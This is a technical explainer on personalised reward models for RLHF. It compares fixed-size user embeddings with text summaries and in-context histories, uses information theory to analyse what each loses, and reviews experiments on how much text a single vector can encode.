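# Compressing a user's textual preference data into a single embedding

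## How a reward model is fitted to an individual user

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an AI system's response to it, and returns a numerical score that should match how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A personalised reward model scores a response by how much one particular user would like it, so it needs information about that user. Many designs supply this information as a user embedding, a fixed-size list of numbers that another part of the system computes from what the user has written and chosen.

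### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models come from a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's judgements of responses and fit a reward model to those judgements. Third, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer process, and for mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers can use the check itself as the reward. A reward model is useful where no check exists and people's preferences differ, such as in how much detail to give or how much sympathy to show someone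 who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation.

Most of the judgements are preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one of which the user chose. The chosen response is the one the user liked better, though it may not be good or even correct. Developers ask for comparisons because, as Lambert notes, people find it much easier to tell a better answer from a worse one than to write a good answer themselves. Paid annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one response to the other, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. Products also occasionally show ordinary users two responses, or offer a thumbs-up button, which records a judgement on a single response rather than a pair.

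To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the 1950s for paired comparisons. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The rule then gives the chance that a person prefers A to B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose someone asks how to sleep better, and the reward model gives a three-line answer a score of 2.0 and a long formatted plan a score of 1.0. Since σ(2.0 − 1.0) is about 0.73, the model predicts that people will pick the short answer about 73 times in 100. Scores of 12 and 11 would lead to the same prediction, because only the difference matters. A difference of 3 gives about 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5.

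For each preference pair, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the person chose. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the short answer and 1.31 if they chose the long plan. With the larger loss, the program changes the model's parameters more, to bring the two scores closer together or reverse their order. Repeating this over many thousands of pairs yields a model whose scores fit the recorded choices as well as they can. Because the model predicts probabilities, it can allow for inconsistent choices, but it doesn't take into account who is choosing.

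### Two users, one score

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the problem with a reward model that doesn't take the user into account. One user prefers the formal of two responses and another prefers the casual one. Call them Ana and Ben, and let d be the formal response's score minus the casual response's. Ana's choice adds −log σ(d) to the loss and Ben's adds −log σ(−d). The sum is lowest at d = 0, where the model predicts that each user is equally likely to choose either response, although both are certain of their preference. Any other value of d predicts one user's choice correctly and the other's incorrectly. The model receives the same prompt and responses for both users, so it must give them the same scores. Adding more choices from each user in equal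 numbers, or using a larger network, would therefore not move the minimum.

When users disagree, a single reward model favors the majority. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single Bradley-Terry reward model, if it can give any response any score, predicts the exact share of users who made each choice. If seven users in ten pick the formal response, the model predicts that choice with probability 0.7 for every user and ranks the formal response first for all of them. If each user is certain of their preference, the prediction is off by 0.3 for the seven and by 0.7 for the other three. With a nine-to-one split, the errors are 0.1 and 0.9. The paper also proves that the error is always larger for the minority and that the gap widens as the majority grows. A real network shares its parameters across many prompts, so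 it only approximates these figures, but it favors the majority in the same way.

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on a Pets dataset in which half of the simulated users prefer to discuss dogs and half prefer cats. A single reward model shared by all users picked the right response in 44% of held-out preference pairs, which is no better than guessing. Reward models that also received information about the user reached 100%.

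Users in Pets differ in only one way, so it provides little evidence of how much real people disagree. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) includes ratings from 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, of how important various qualities are in an AI model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with a fairly narrow spread. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with ratings spread widely above and below. A single reward model may do well enough on qualities like the first three, where people mostly agree.

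Recent estimates of how much it helps to know the user differ. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) compared ways of choosing among ready-made responses from several language models. Choosing by the prompt alone had a predicted win rate of 54% against always serving the model that users like best on average, and choosing by both the prompt and the user's preferences raised it to 65%. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants for a blind test and found that fitting a language model to each person improved only slightly on training it on everyone's pooled preferences.

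### Giving the reward model a second input

The remedy for Ana and Ben is to tell the reward model whose taste it should predict. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, did this by adding an input z that stands for the user. The score of a response becomes r(response | z), where the bar means "given", and the Bradley-Terry rule keeps its shape:

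P(A preferred to B | z) = σ(r(A | z) − r(B | z)).

One response can now have two scores. In the simplest version z is a short list of weights. Suppose the shared part of the model rates the formal response 3 for formality and 1 for warmth, and the casual response 1 for formality and 3 for warmth. If Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, the formal response scores 2.8 for her and the casual one 1.2, and the model predicts that she picks the formal response with probability 0.83. Ben's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, his scores come out the other way round, and the prediction for him is 0.17. Each user's choices now pull on separate weights, so neither cancels the other. (In practice the model learns its own qualities from the data, and nothing guarantees that they will match words like "formality".)

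If the reward model were used only for users seen in training, z could be an account number. For any other user, the system has to infer z from what the user has written and chosen, and the inferred z can take three main forms.

A user's preference data can be compressed into a user embedding, which is a list of numbers. An encoder produces the embedding from the data, and a reward decoder uses it to score responses. The two are usually trained together, so the meaning of the numbers depends on how the decoder has learned to use them, and a person can't interpret them by looking at them. Poddar and colleagues introduced one such method, variational preference learning. In tests of it by Nam and colleagues, the embedding has 512 numbers regardless of how many choices the user has made. Li and colleagues don't use an encoder to produce the embedding. They learn one for each known user during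 training, look it up by the user's identifier, and use a generic embedding for unknown users. If the user has also supplied a written description, their system passes it along word by word with the embedding, and that part grows with the length of the text.

Or z can be a few sentences that a language model writes to summarize the user. One summary from PLUS, a method by Nam and colleagues, begins "The user is interested in information about cat behavior and properties". The user can read such a summary and could correct it.

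The remaining option, in-context conditioning, gives the reward model the user's past examples in full, rather than a digest, before the responses it has to score. This discards nothing, but the reward model may still miss relevant information in a long record.

### What the user's data contain

All three start from textual preference data, meaning any text that bears on what a user prefers. In PRISM, this data takes several forms. Before talking to any model, participants wrote a "constitution" describing how an AI should and should not behave, and a short account of their own values. They then held up to about six conversations on subjects they chose. Up to four language models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two new answers to rate at each turn.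 Afterwards, participants wrote what had been good, bad or missing, in 29 words on average. The 1,500 participants produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated responses, or about 46 ratings each.

Preference pairs don't record how strongly a user preferred one response to the other. A pair of responses rated 90 and 20 and a pair rated 55 and 50 both become "the first one chosen". Pairs also omit the reason for the choice. Ben may have picked the casual response for its tone, its length, or an example he liked, and it would take several more choices to tell which. A sentence in his own words could give the reason directly. It could also add a condition that would take many choices to infer, such as wanting jokes in a story but not in a work email. However, self-descriptions can be unreliable. Kirk and colleagues found that what PRISM participants had called important in the survey correlated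 only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular responses.

The encoder in variational preference learning accepts only pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Nam and colleagues point out that people using an assistant normally see one response at a time, so most of the evidence about their taste is in questions and follow-up remarks that have no rejected alternative. An embedding built only from pairs omits that evidence, no matter how many dimensions it has.

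### Why a small, fixed-size z appeals to developers

Commercial assistants mostly personalise with text. *PRISM-X* (Kirk et al.) notes that they insert information about the user into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) describes an OpenAI memory system that revises its stored information about each user to keep it relevant. The argument for using an embedding instead rests largely on the resources needed to process this text.

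A language model's attention mechanism relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to the others, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the text's length. According to *Latent Personal Memory* (2026), putting a user's whole history in front of each request therefore causes long delays and uses a lot of memory, while a compact learned memory needs about the same resources however long the history becomes. A reward model that reads histories has to handle this extra text for every response it scores. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, which tested a model that writes responses, the embedding took up the space of 10 tokens per user, against 175 for a description of the user's demographics and 581 for a prompt that included a written profile. Participants also preferred the model with the embedding, but its developers had retrained only that model on preference data, so the ratings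 do not show that the embedding was the better description.

The embedding has an even larger advantage in storage. At four bytes per number, a 512-number embedding takes two kilobytes, so embeddings for a billion users would fit in about two terabytes. A separate reward model for each user would take around a gigabyte per person, even if each model were small, with half a billion parameters.

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) lists scarce feedback and unseen users among the main difficulties of personalised reward modelling. A new user provides even less data than a participant in PRISM, which has between five and six conversations per person. A short z helps because it leaves few numbers to estimate. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) infers a user's weights from 10 responses, and Lee and colleagues' encoder produces them in one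 pass with no further training. Shenfeld's group acknowledges that a short list of weights will miss some preferences unless people's preferences vary along a small number of dimensions.

Nam and colleagues suggest that squeezing all of a user's context into a fixed-length vector sacrifices performance. On tests harder than Pets, variational preference learning did little better than a single reward model. They also cite research on turning text into vectors and back again, but a reward model only has to predict which of two responses the user would choose, not recover the text. The relevant comparison is how accurately a reward model predicts a user's choices on new preference pairs when it receives only the embedding and when it can use all the data from which the encoder made it. Any loss of accuracy could come from the size of the vector or from the way the encoder learned to fill it,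 so the two causes need to be separated.

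## What it means to lose information

Whether an embedding loses information depends on the standard used. The strictest is exact reconstruction, which requires that the user's text be recoverable word for word from the embedding. A reward model only needs the embedding to be sufficient, meaning that an ideal reader could predict the user's choices from it as well as from the full data. But the reward decoder is a network of limited size and may miss information that an ideal reader would find, so a third standard is how much of the information the decoder can use.

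### Exact reconstruction

Individual operations inside a neural network discard information. A common one replaces every negative number with zero, and The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?* concludes from this that an embedding can't retain everything in the text. But *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a language model built from smooth operations almost surely gives every prompt a different final vector. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their vectors varies smoothly with the network's parameters. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that random starting parameters have zero probability of landing on it. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters give the two prompts different vectors. Ordinary training steps don't move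 the parameters onto the thin set either. In billions of comparisons on six language models, the researchers found no two prompts with the same vector.

In principle, then, one vector identifies the whole text. But the proof treats the vector's numbers as exact, and a single number with unlimited digits could encode any amount of text. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, so a vector cannot hold all of a text beyond some length, as The Gradient also points out. Recovering the text is a separate problem. The recovery algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues uses the vectors at every position in the text, and they leave efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute. A reward decoder could face the same difficulty even if the embedding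 has lost no information.

### Sufficiency

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of sufficiency in 1920. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times to estimate how often it lands heads. A full record of the tosses takes up to 100 bits. The number of heads has only 101 possible values, so it takes less than 7 bits. If the tosses are independent, this number gives just as good an estimate as the full record, because the order of heads and tails adds no information about the coin's bias.

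For a user, write D for the full data and z for whatever the system computes from it. Then z is sufficient if, for every prompt x and every pair of responses A and B that the reward model will have to judge,

P(A preferred to B | x, A, B, z) = P(A preferred to B | x, A, B, D).

An embedding that met this condition could leave out the user's spelling mistakes and the plots of their short stories, as long as neither affected which response the user would choose.

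An embedding can lose information about a user without any drop in preference accuracy, which makes accuracy a less strict test than this equation. Suppose the predicted probability that Ana chooses the formal response is 0.95 using her full data and 0.6 using the embedding. If she chooses it, both predictions count as correct, but the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.51.

### Why a summary loses information too

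Information theory provides a way to measure how far an embedding falls short of sufficiency. It expresses uncertainty as entropy, written H and counted in bits. A choice that could equally well go either way has an entropy of 1 bit. If 90% of people would pick the same response, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if everyone would, it is zero. The mutual information between X and Y is the average amount by which learning X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

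I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here Y is the user's choice on a new preference pair, and X is either the user's data or the embedding.

The data processing inequality states that no computation on the data can increase this quantity. If z depends on the user only through D, then

I(z; Y) ≤ I(D; Y),

and the two sides are equal only when z is sufficient for that choice. The reason is that anyone who has D can compute z from it, so an ideal reader of D can always predict at least as well as an ideal reader of z.

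The inequality applies to a written summary as well as to an embedding, even when the summary states something that appears nowhere in the user's history. For example, a language model might read three requests for recipes without meat and write that the user is probably a vegetarian. The model has combined the user's data with general knowledge about people, and an ideal reader could draw the same conclusion from the requests themselves. A summary can contain new information about the user only if something new goes into it, such as a correction the user makes by hand.

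### A history reduced to one bit

Suppose a user's long history shows that they prefer cats to dogs and rabbits to birds. Users are evenly split on each preference, and neither preference predicts the other. A system reduces the history to one bit, which is 1 if the user prefers cats and 0 if they prefer dogs.

When one response is about cats and the other about dogs, a model that knows nothing about the user has 1 bit of uncertainty about which response the user prefers. The stored bit removes all of that uncertainty, so the system has lost no information relevant to these questions. When the responses are about rabbits and birds, the stored bit doesn't help. The full history would show which response the user prefers, so the system has lost all the information relevant to that choice.

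Information can also be partly lost. If 75% of people who prefer cats also preferred rabbits to birds, and 75% of people who prefer dogs preferred birds to rabbits, the stored bit would remove 0.19 bits of the uncertainty about which of the two a person prefers. The developer therefore can't call an embedding sufficient without specifying the questions it has to help answer, and has to guess some of those questions in advance unless the full history is kept.

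Nam and colleagues ran an experiment much like this one. They trained reward models on users who preferred cats or dogs, then tested them on new users whose histories and questions were about birds and rabbits. The accuracy of variational preference learning fell from 100% to 45%, which is within the margin of error of guessing. Unlike the one-bit system, its encoder received the relevant history, and it had 512 numbers to record it in. But the training data had only required it to distinguish a preference for cats from a preference for dogs. The result doesn't show whether the encoder left out the new preference or the decoder failed to recognise it.

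### Information that the decoder can use

In-context conditioning discards nothing, but it also did worse in this experiment, falling from 100% to 72.5%. PLUS, in which a language model first summarized the new users' histories, reached 94%. By the data processing inequality, those summaries can't have contained more information about the users than the histories did. The most likely explanation is that the reward model could make better use of a short summary than of a list of examples.

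Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that allows for this. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing. The definition therefore replaces the ideal reader with a set V of models that the actual reader is able to use. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can achieve without X. The usable information is the difference:

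I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible model, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer holds, so a computation such as decryption can increase usable information.

The definition suits reward models because its loss is the negative log probability that they already minimise. Let V be the set of reward decoders that a developer could train. The usable information in an embedding is how much it lowers the loss of the best decoder in V. Ana and Ben always make opposite choices, so a reward model without the user's identity as input has a loss of 1 bit per choice (taking logarithms to base 2). With the weights given earlier, the model assigns each user's actual choice a probability of 0.83, and the loss falls to 0.27 bits. The weights therefore supply at least 0.73 bits of usable information per choice,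 since a better decoder may exist.

An embedding can also contain a fact in a form that its decoder can't use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that this can happen when the encoding is highly nonlinear. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and a user prefers formal responses exactly when the two numbers are equal. A decoder that multiplies the numbers can predict every choice. A decoder that can only add them, each with a fixed weight, can't lower its average loss at all, even though the embedding has the highest possible mutual information with the preference.

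*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) discusses the more striking case of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only from the rules and from games against itself. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures the trained program contains very little information, yet its play is superhuman. The paper resolves this apparent paradox by defining information relative to the observer's computing power. In the same way, a large model that works through a user's history can do part of a small reward model's job in advance. In the birds and rabbits experiment, the summarizer had 3 billion parameters and the reward model had half a billion.

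An encoder can do this too, so the argument alone doesn't favor text over embeddings. Text does have the advantage that a reward model built from a language model can already read English, while it has to learn what the numbers in an embedding mean from the preference data.

### How many bits choices and text can supply

How much information can be lost depends on the kind of data the user provided. A choice between two responses has two possible outcomes, so n choices have at most 2^n combinations of outcomes. Given the pairs shown, the choices can add at most n bits of information about the user. Ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 types of user, however long and detailed the responses were.

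Real choices add less than one bit each. A pair on which 90% of people agree adds at most 0.47 bits, a choice that the user's earlier choices already predict adds little, and a choice made at random adds nothing. A rating on a 100-point scale can add more, up to 6.6 bits. The limit of n bits also excludes anything the pairs themselves reveal about the user. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, which are evidence about them just as any other text would be. Storing n bits may also not be enough, because knowing that a user chose the first response is no help without some record of what the two responses were.

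Free text has a much higher limit. The classic estimate comes from Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), in which a person guesses a passage one letter at a time and learns the right letter after each mistake. In one round, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly. Shannon pointed out that a record of the mistakes alone contains as much information as the passage, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could fill in the rest. The record would be useless to anyone who guessed differently, much as an embedding is useless to a decoder that was not trained with its encoder. From scores in guessing games like this, Shannon estimated that English conveys about one bit per letter.

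A 500-word page has about 2,750 characters, at Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word plus a space. *A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) lists estimates from 0.6 to 1.77 bits per character, which would give the page between 1,650 and about 4,900 bits. Language models now allow a more direct measurement because they assign a probability to every token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) used one to measure 925 stories from Reddit and found an average of 3.7 bits per token. At the paper's assumed three to four characters per token, the page would have roughly 2,500 to 3,400 bits.

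In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that web text becomes more predictable as a model sees more of the preceding text, out to about 10,000 characters. Later pages of a continuous text therefore tend to add somewhat less information than the first, so no single figure per page is exact, but 3,000 bits is close enough for a rough comparison. At one bit per character, even the 29-word comments that PRISM participants wrote after their conversations would contain about 160 bits each, while a choice contains at most one.

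Most of the bits in a user's text have nothing to do with preferences. A page about a holiday in Portugal may contain 3,000 bits but barely any indication of how its author wants an AI to answer questions. The request "keep it short" takes about 13 bits to encode at Shannon's rate, but if half of all users want short answers, it removes only 1 bit of uncertainty about whether this user does. A text's entropy is an upper limit on how much the text reveals about the user, and the true amount may be far lower.

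### Four premises in the case against embeddings

As an argument for replacing embeddings with text, the suggestion by Nam and colleagues that a fixed-length vector sacrifices performance depends on four premises:

1. The vector is too small to hold the user's data.
2. What the vector drops matters to the reward.
3. Training does not find an encoding that keeps what matters.
4. Text keeps it better.

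If the vector is too small to hold all the information that matters, better training can't recover what is lost, and the developer needs a larger vector or another representation. If the loss comes from training instead, a larger vector may lose just as much. Even a serious loss from embeddings is a reason to switch to text only if text loses less.

Researchers can test how much text a vector can hold by encoding longer and longer texts and checking how much a purpose-built decoder recovers. A 512-number embedding takes up two kilobytes, or 16,384 bits, which is enough in raw terms for about five pages of English, but a trained network may be able to use only part of that capacity. For research on turning text into vectors, Nam's group cite *vec2text with Round-Trip Translations* (2022), which trained a network to pass sentences from the web through a narrow bottleneck and reproduce them.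 The paper reports that its improved training method produced a vector space with all four target properties. This result is weak support for the claim that a user embedding must sacrifice performance.

Whether the lost information matters to the reward depends on people's preferences as well as on the vectors. One test is to shorten the embedding step by step and see when predictions on new preference pairs get worse. If ten numbers predict as well as 500, the other 490 held information that didn't affect the choices tested. The test pairs should cover subjects absent from the user's history. Otherwise, an embedding could pass in the same way as the bit that records only whether the user prefers cats or dogs.

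Nam's group also ran tests harder than Pets, which provide evidence about training. These tests use UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, with simulated users who care about particular qualities out of helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Recording which of the four qualities a user cares about takes at most four bits, so a vector of 512 numbers is large enough. Yet on one version of the test, the reward model with an embedding reached 58.4%, against 58.1% for a single reward model shared by all users. An oracle given a sentence naming the user's preferred qualities reached 69.1%. PLUS reached 69.4% using summaries of the users' past choices, so those choices contained the necessary information. The fault must lie in the encoder, the decoder or how they were trained together. One candidate is posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user nearly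 the same embedding and the decoder doesn't use it. Swapping two users' embeddings would help detect this, because the predictions would hardly change if collapse had occurred.

A fair test of whether text does better than an embedding would give the encoder and the summarizer the same data, similar computing power and equally well-trained reward models, and would vary the length of the summary. *RLPF* (2024) trained a language model to summarize users' past activity so that another model could predict what they would do next. On a dataset of film ratings, longer summaries generally led to better predictions, which suggests that the shorter ones left out useful information. The result of comparing one embedding with one summary could therefore change with a larger vector or a tighter word limit.

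## How much text one vector can hold

How much text a vector can hold depends heavily on how the vector is made. A language model can reproduce about two pages of text from a vector optimised at length for that specific text. Most personalised reward models instead require an encoder that reads the text once and outputs a single vector. So far, such encoders have preserved only enough to recover a sentence or a short paragraph.

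### Fitting one vector to one text

*Discovering Useful Sentence Representations from Large Pretrained Language Models* (2020) recovered sentences from a single vector added inside GPT-2, an early language model, but less reliably for longer sentences. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov et al., 2025) tested the limits of the same idea and recovered up to 1,568 tokens from one vector.

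Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. The researchers placed one extra list of this length in front of a text and filled it with random values. They froze the model's own parameters, so only the numbers in the extra vector could change. The model then predicts each token t_i of the text from the vector m and all the tokens before it, and the loss is

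L(m) = −Σ log P(t_i | m, t_1, …, t_(i−1)).

An optimiser calculates how a small change in each of the 4,096 numbers would affect this loss, then moves them all in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this up to 5,000 times, stopping early if the model predicts every token correctly. The resulting vector works only for that text, so each new text needs a new search starting from random numbers. With a large model and a long text, a search takes 10 to 20 minutes on a high-end GPU.

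With Llama-3.1-8B, the method worked on book passages of 1,568 tokens, or roughly 6,500 characters, and the next length tested was 2,048 tokens. The test used 50 passages at each of a fixed set of lengths, and a length counted as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

At 16 bits per number, the vector has 65,536 bits. Llama's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so specifying one of them at random takes about 17 bits, and the vector could specify at most 3,860 tokens. By that measure it reached 40% of its limit. But a language model can guess many tokens of ordinary prose without any help, so the token count overstates what the vector contributes. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured the information gain,

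C = H(text) − H(text | m),

where H is the total number of bits of uncertainty the model has about the text, without and then with the vector. For the book passages the gain averaged 4,866 bits, which is about 7% of the vector's raw size and a little over one bit per number.

*Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives a vector's capacity as d × log₂ B bits, where d is how many of the vector's numbers a decoder can use and B is how many different values it can distinguish for each. A 16-bit number has up to 65,536 possible values, but a gain of 1.2 bits per number would correspond to Llama distinguishing only two or three.

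The information gain stayed nearly the same whatever the text. The model reproduced a passage perfectly if it contained less uncertainty than the model's limit. If it contained more, the vector removed only about the same number of bits. Fan fiction published after October 2024, too late for the models' training data, gave almost the same results as the books, so memorisation does not explain them. With words drawn at random, which no model can predict, the longest text the vector could hold fell to 792 tokens, but the gain was still 4,541 bits. The vector's limit is therefore in bits, and it can hold more words when the text is predictable.

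### Capacity depends on the decoder

The number of bits varied greatly between models, as these results on book passages show. Pythia is an older family of research models, and Mamba is a design that doesn't use attention.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest text (tokens) | Information gain (bits) | Bits per number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 96 | 431 | 0.4 |
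| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 0.4 |
| Mamba-1.4B | 2,048 | 512 | 1,600 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 1.2 |

Kuratov and colleagues caution that bits are not strictly comparable between models with different vocabularies. Even so, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced a text three times as long as Pythia-1.4B did from a vector of the same size. The researchers attribute such gaps to the quality of the models' original training.

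In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tested the decoder's role by keeping only the first few layers of a model, retraining it briefly to repair the damage, and measuring how much text it could reproduce from one vector. With the same number of dimensions in the vector each time, Qwen3-8B reproduced 119 tokens with one layer, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 with all 36.

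This matters for reward models because they are often small. The one in Nam's experiments had half a billion parameters, and the model closest in size in the table, Pythia-410M, reproduced 96 tokens. A reward model might do better, since Pythia uses its vectors poorly and Kuratov's group never let the decoder adapt to them, as a reward decoder can in training. Still, doubling the length of the embedding may help little if the decoder stays the same.

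The method also doesn't save disk space. The 4,096-number vector takes up 8,192 bytes, and the text it reproduces is about 0.8 times that size. Zlib, an ordinary compression program, shrinks the same kind of text to less than half its length, and a standard coding scheme that uses Pythia-160M's predictions shrinks it to about a seventh, or under 1,000 bytes. The vector does save space in the model's input, where it takes up one position instead of 1,568, and this avoids much of the computation that attention requires.

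### Reproducing a text and using it

Kuratov's group gave the model the true text up to each point before it predicted the next token, so a mistake did not affect later predictions. Tarasov and colleagues repeated the 1,568-token experiment and then had the model write the text from the vector alone. On average it got 40% of the tokens right, with some texts nearly perfect and others almost entirely lost. The few remaining errors tended to fall on the first or second token, and after a wrong start the model continued with a different text.

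Their own method avoids this by lengthening the text gradually. It finds a vector for the first token, then adds one token at a time, adjusting the vector until the model reproduces the whole text. It stops when it can't do this perfectly within a set number of steps. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens this way without error. A variant that searched within a 256-dimensional slice of the space reached 1,697. The original capacity estimate therefore still holds, even though many of the original vectors fail when the model has to generate the text on its own.

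The model's ability to reproduce a text perfectly from a vector was a poor guide to whether it could use that text. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of which ending best fits a passage, Llama's accuracy fell from 62% to 41% when a vector encoding the passage was placed before the full passage. Guessing gives 25%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions for which the model had to write its answer, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. A random vector in the same position did little harm, so the damage came from the values the optimiser had chosen.

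To find the cause, Tarasov's group blocked the model's attention to the vector in some layers but not others. Blocking it in the first several layers restored accuracy on HellaSwag but destroyed the model's ability to reproduce the text. The vector seems to push the model into reciting the passage, leaving it unable to do much else with the text. A vector like this would be useless to a reward decoder, which has to compare two new responses.

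The vectors also don't follow a consistent encoding. When Kuratov and colleagues searched for a vector for the same text from different random starting points, the results were often no more alike than vectors for different texts. Decoding from points on the straight line between two vectors for the same text produced errors. If a system represented users this way, two people with identical histories could end up far apart, and a decoder couldn't apply what it had learned about one to the other.

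Tarasov's group looked for a common code by writing each vector as

e = Wz + b,

where W and b are the same for all texts and only the 256 numbers in z differ. When they fitted W, b and all the z's together on 50 passages, a smaller model called SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 742 tokens per passage. They then kept W and b fixed and searched for a z for each of 50 new passages. The average fell to 8.7 tokens, or 36 bits. A reward model is in much the same position when it meets a new user, because it has to read the new embedding with a decoder fitted to other people. Fifty passages are very few to learn a code from, however, and the optimiser had no incentive to find one that would work on new text.

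Other work suggests that the disorder is not inevitable. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) used two optimised vectors to make a frozen model output hundreds of tokens at once. With one vector, the model could output only a single token. The vectors for a given text formed connected regions, with smooth paths between the vectors. Bondarenko and Palkin (2026), in *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens*, found that tying such vectors to fixed reference points sharply reduced how accurately the model reproduced the text. But they could make the vectors reflect which texts in a batch had similar meanings without any loss of accuracy.

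### Encoders that read the text once

At every step, the optimiser uses the decoder's remaining errors to correct the vector. An encoder outputs a vector without this feedback, using the same parameters for every text. The cramming experiments therefore prove that a good vector exists for a given page, but not that an encoder can learn to produce it.

A developer could in principle run the search for each user instead. At ten minutes per user, a billion users would take about 19,000 years of GPU time, and the developer would have to rerun the search whenever a user's history changed.

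*When Less is More* (2026) describes the usual one-pass arrangement, in which one language model turns a text of L tokens into M vectors and another reconstructs the text from them. The compression rate is L/M. According to Kuratov's group, these encoders typically reach a rate of no more than about 10 for an exact copy. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) reaches about 20, fitting 1,200 to 1,300 tokens into 64 vectors with 98.4% precision. The optimiser's rate was over 1,500. A small encoder can be nearly perfect on very short text. The one in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) packs four tokens into 10 numbers, and its decoder gets more than 99.9% of the tokens right.

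A text autoencoder compresses a whole text into one vector in one pass. Its encoder and decoder are trained together to reproduce the encoder's input. *vec2text with Round-Trip Translations* (2022), which Nam's group cite when they argue that compression reduces performance, studies such a model. Researchers at Google Brain started from a 250-million-parameter Transformer and trained it on 400 million sentences from the web. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* gives the size of the bottleneck, the single vector between encoder and decoder, as 16 to 512 numbers.

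The Google researchers wanted a space of vectors that another program could use to control what a language model writes. Synced's *Google Brain's Vec2Text Models for Sentence Generation Excel in Universality* (2022) describes the four properties they looked for. Every English sentence should have a vector that yields its meaning, every vector should yield a fluent sentence, nearby vectors should yield similar sentences, and one vector should be able to yield the same meaning in different words. An autoencoder trained only to copy its input does badly by these criteria because its vector space is poorly organised. The researchers therefore paraphrased each sentence by having a program translate it into another language and back, then trained the model on the resulting pairs. This worked much better than copying, and better than the common method of removing words from the input and having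 the model restore them.

The model handled one sentence at a time and was meant to preserve meaning rather than wording. The study included no users, histories or preferences, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a reward model would lose with a smaller embedding. Its main finding is that how the researchers trained the autoencoder determined whether the vectors were useful.

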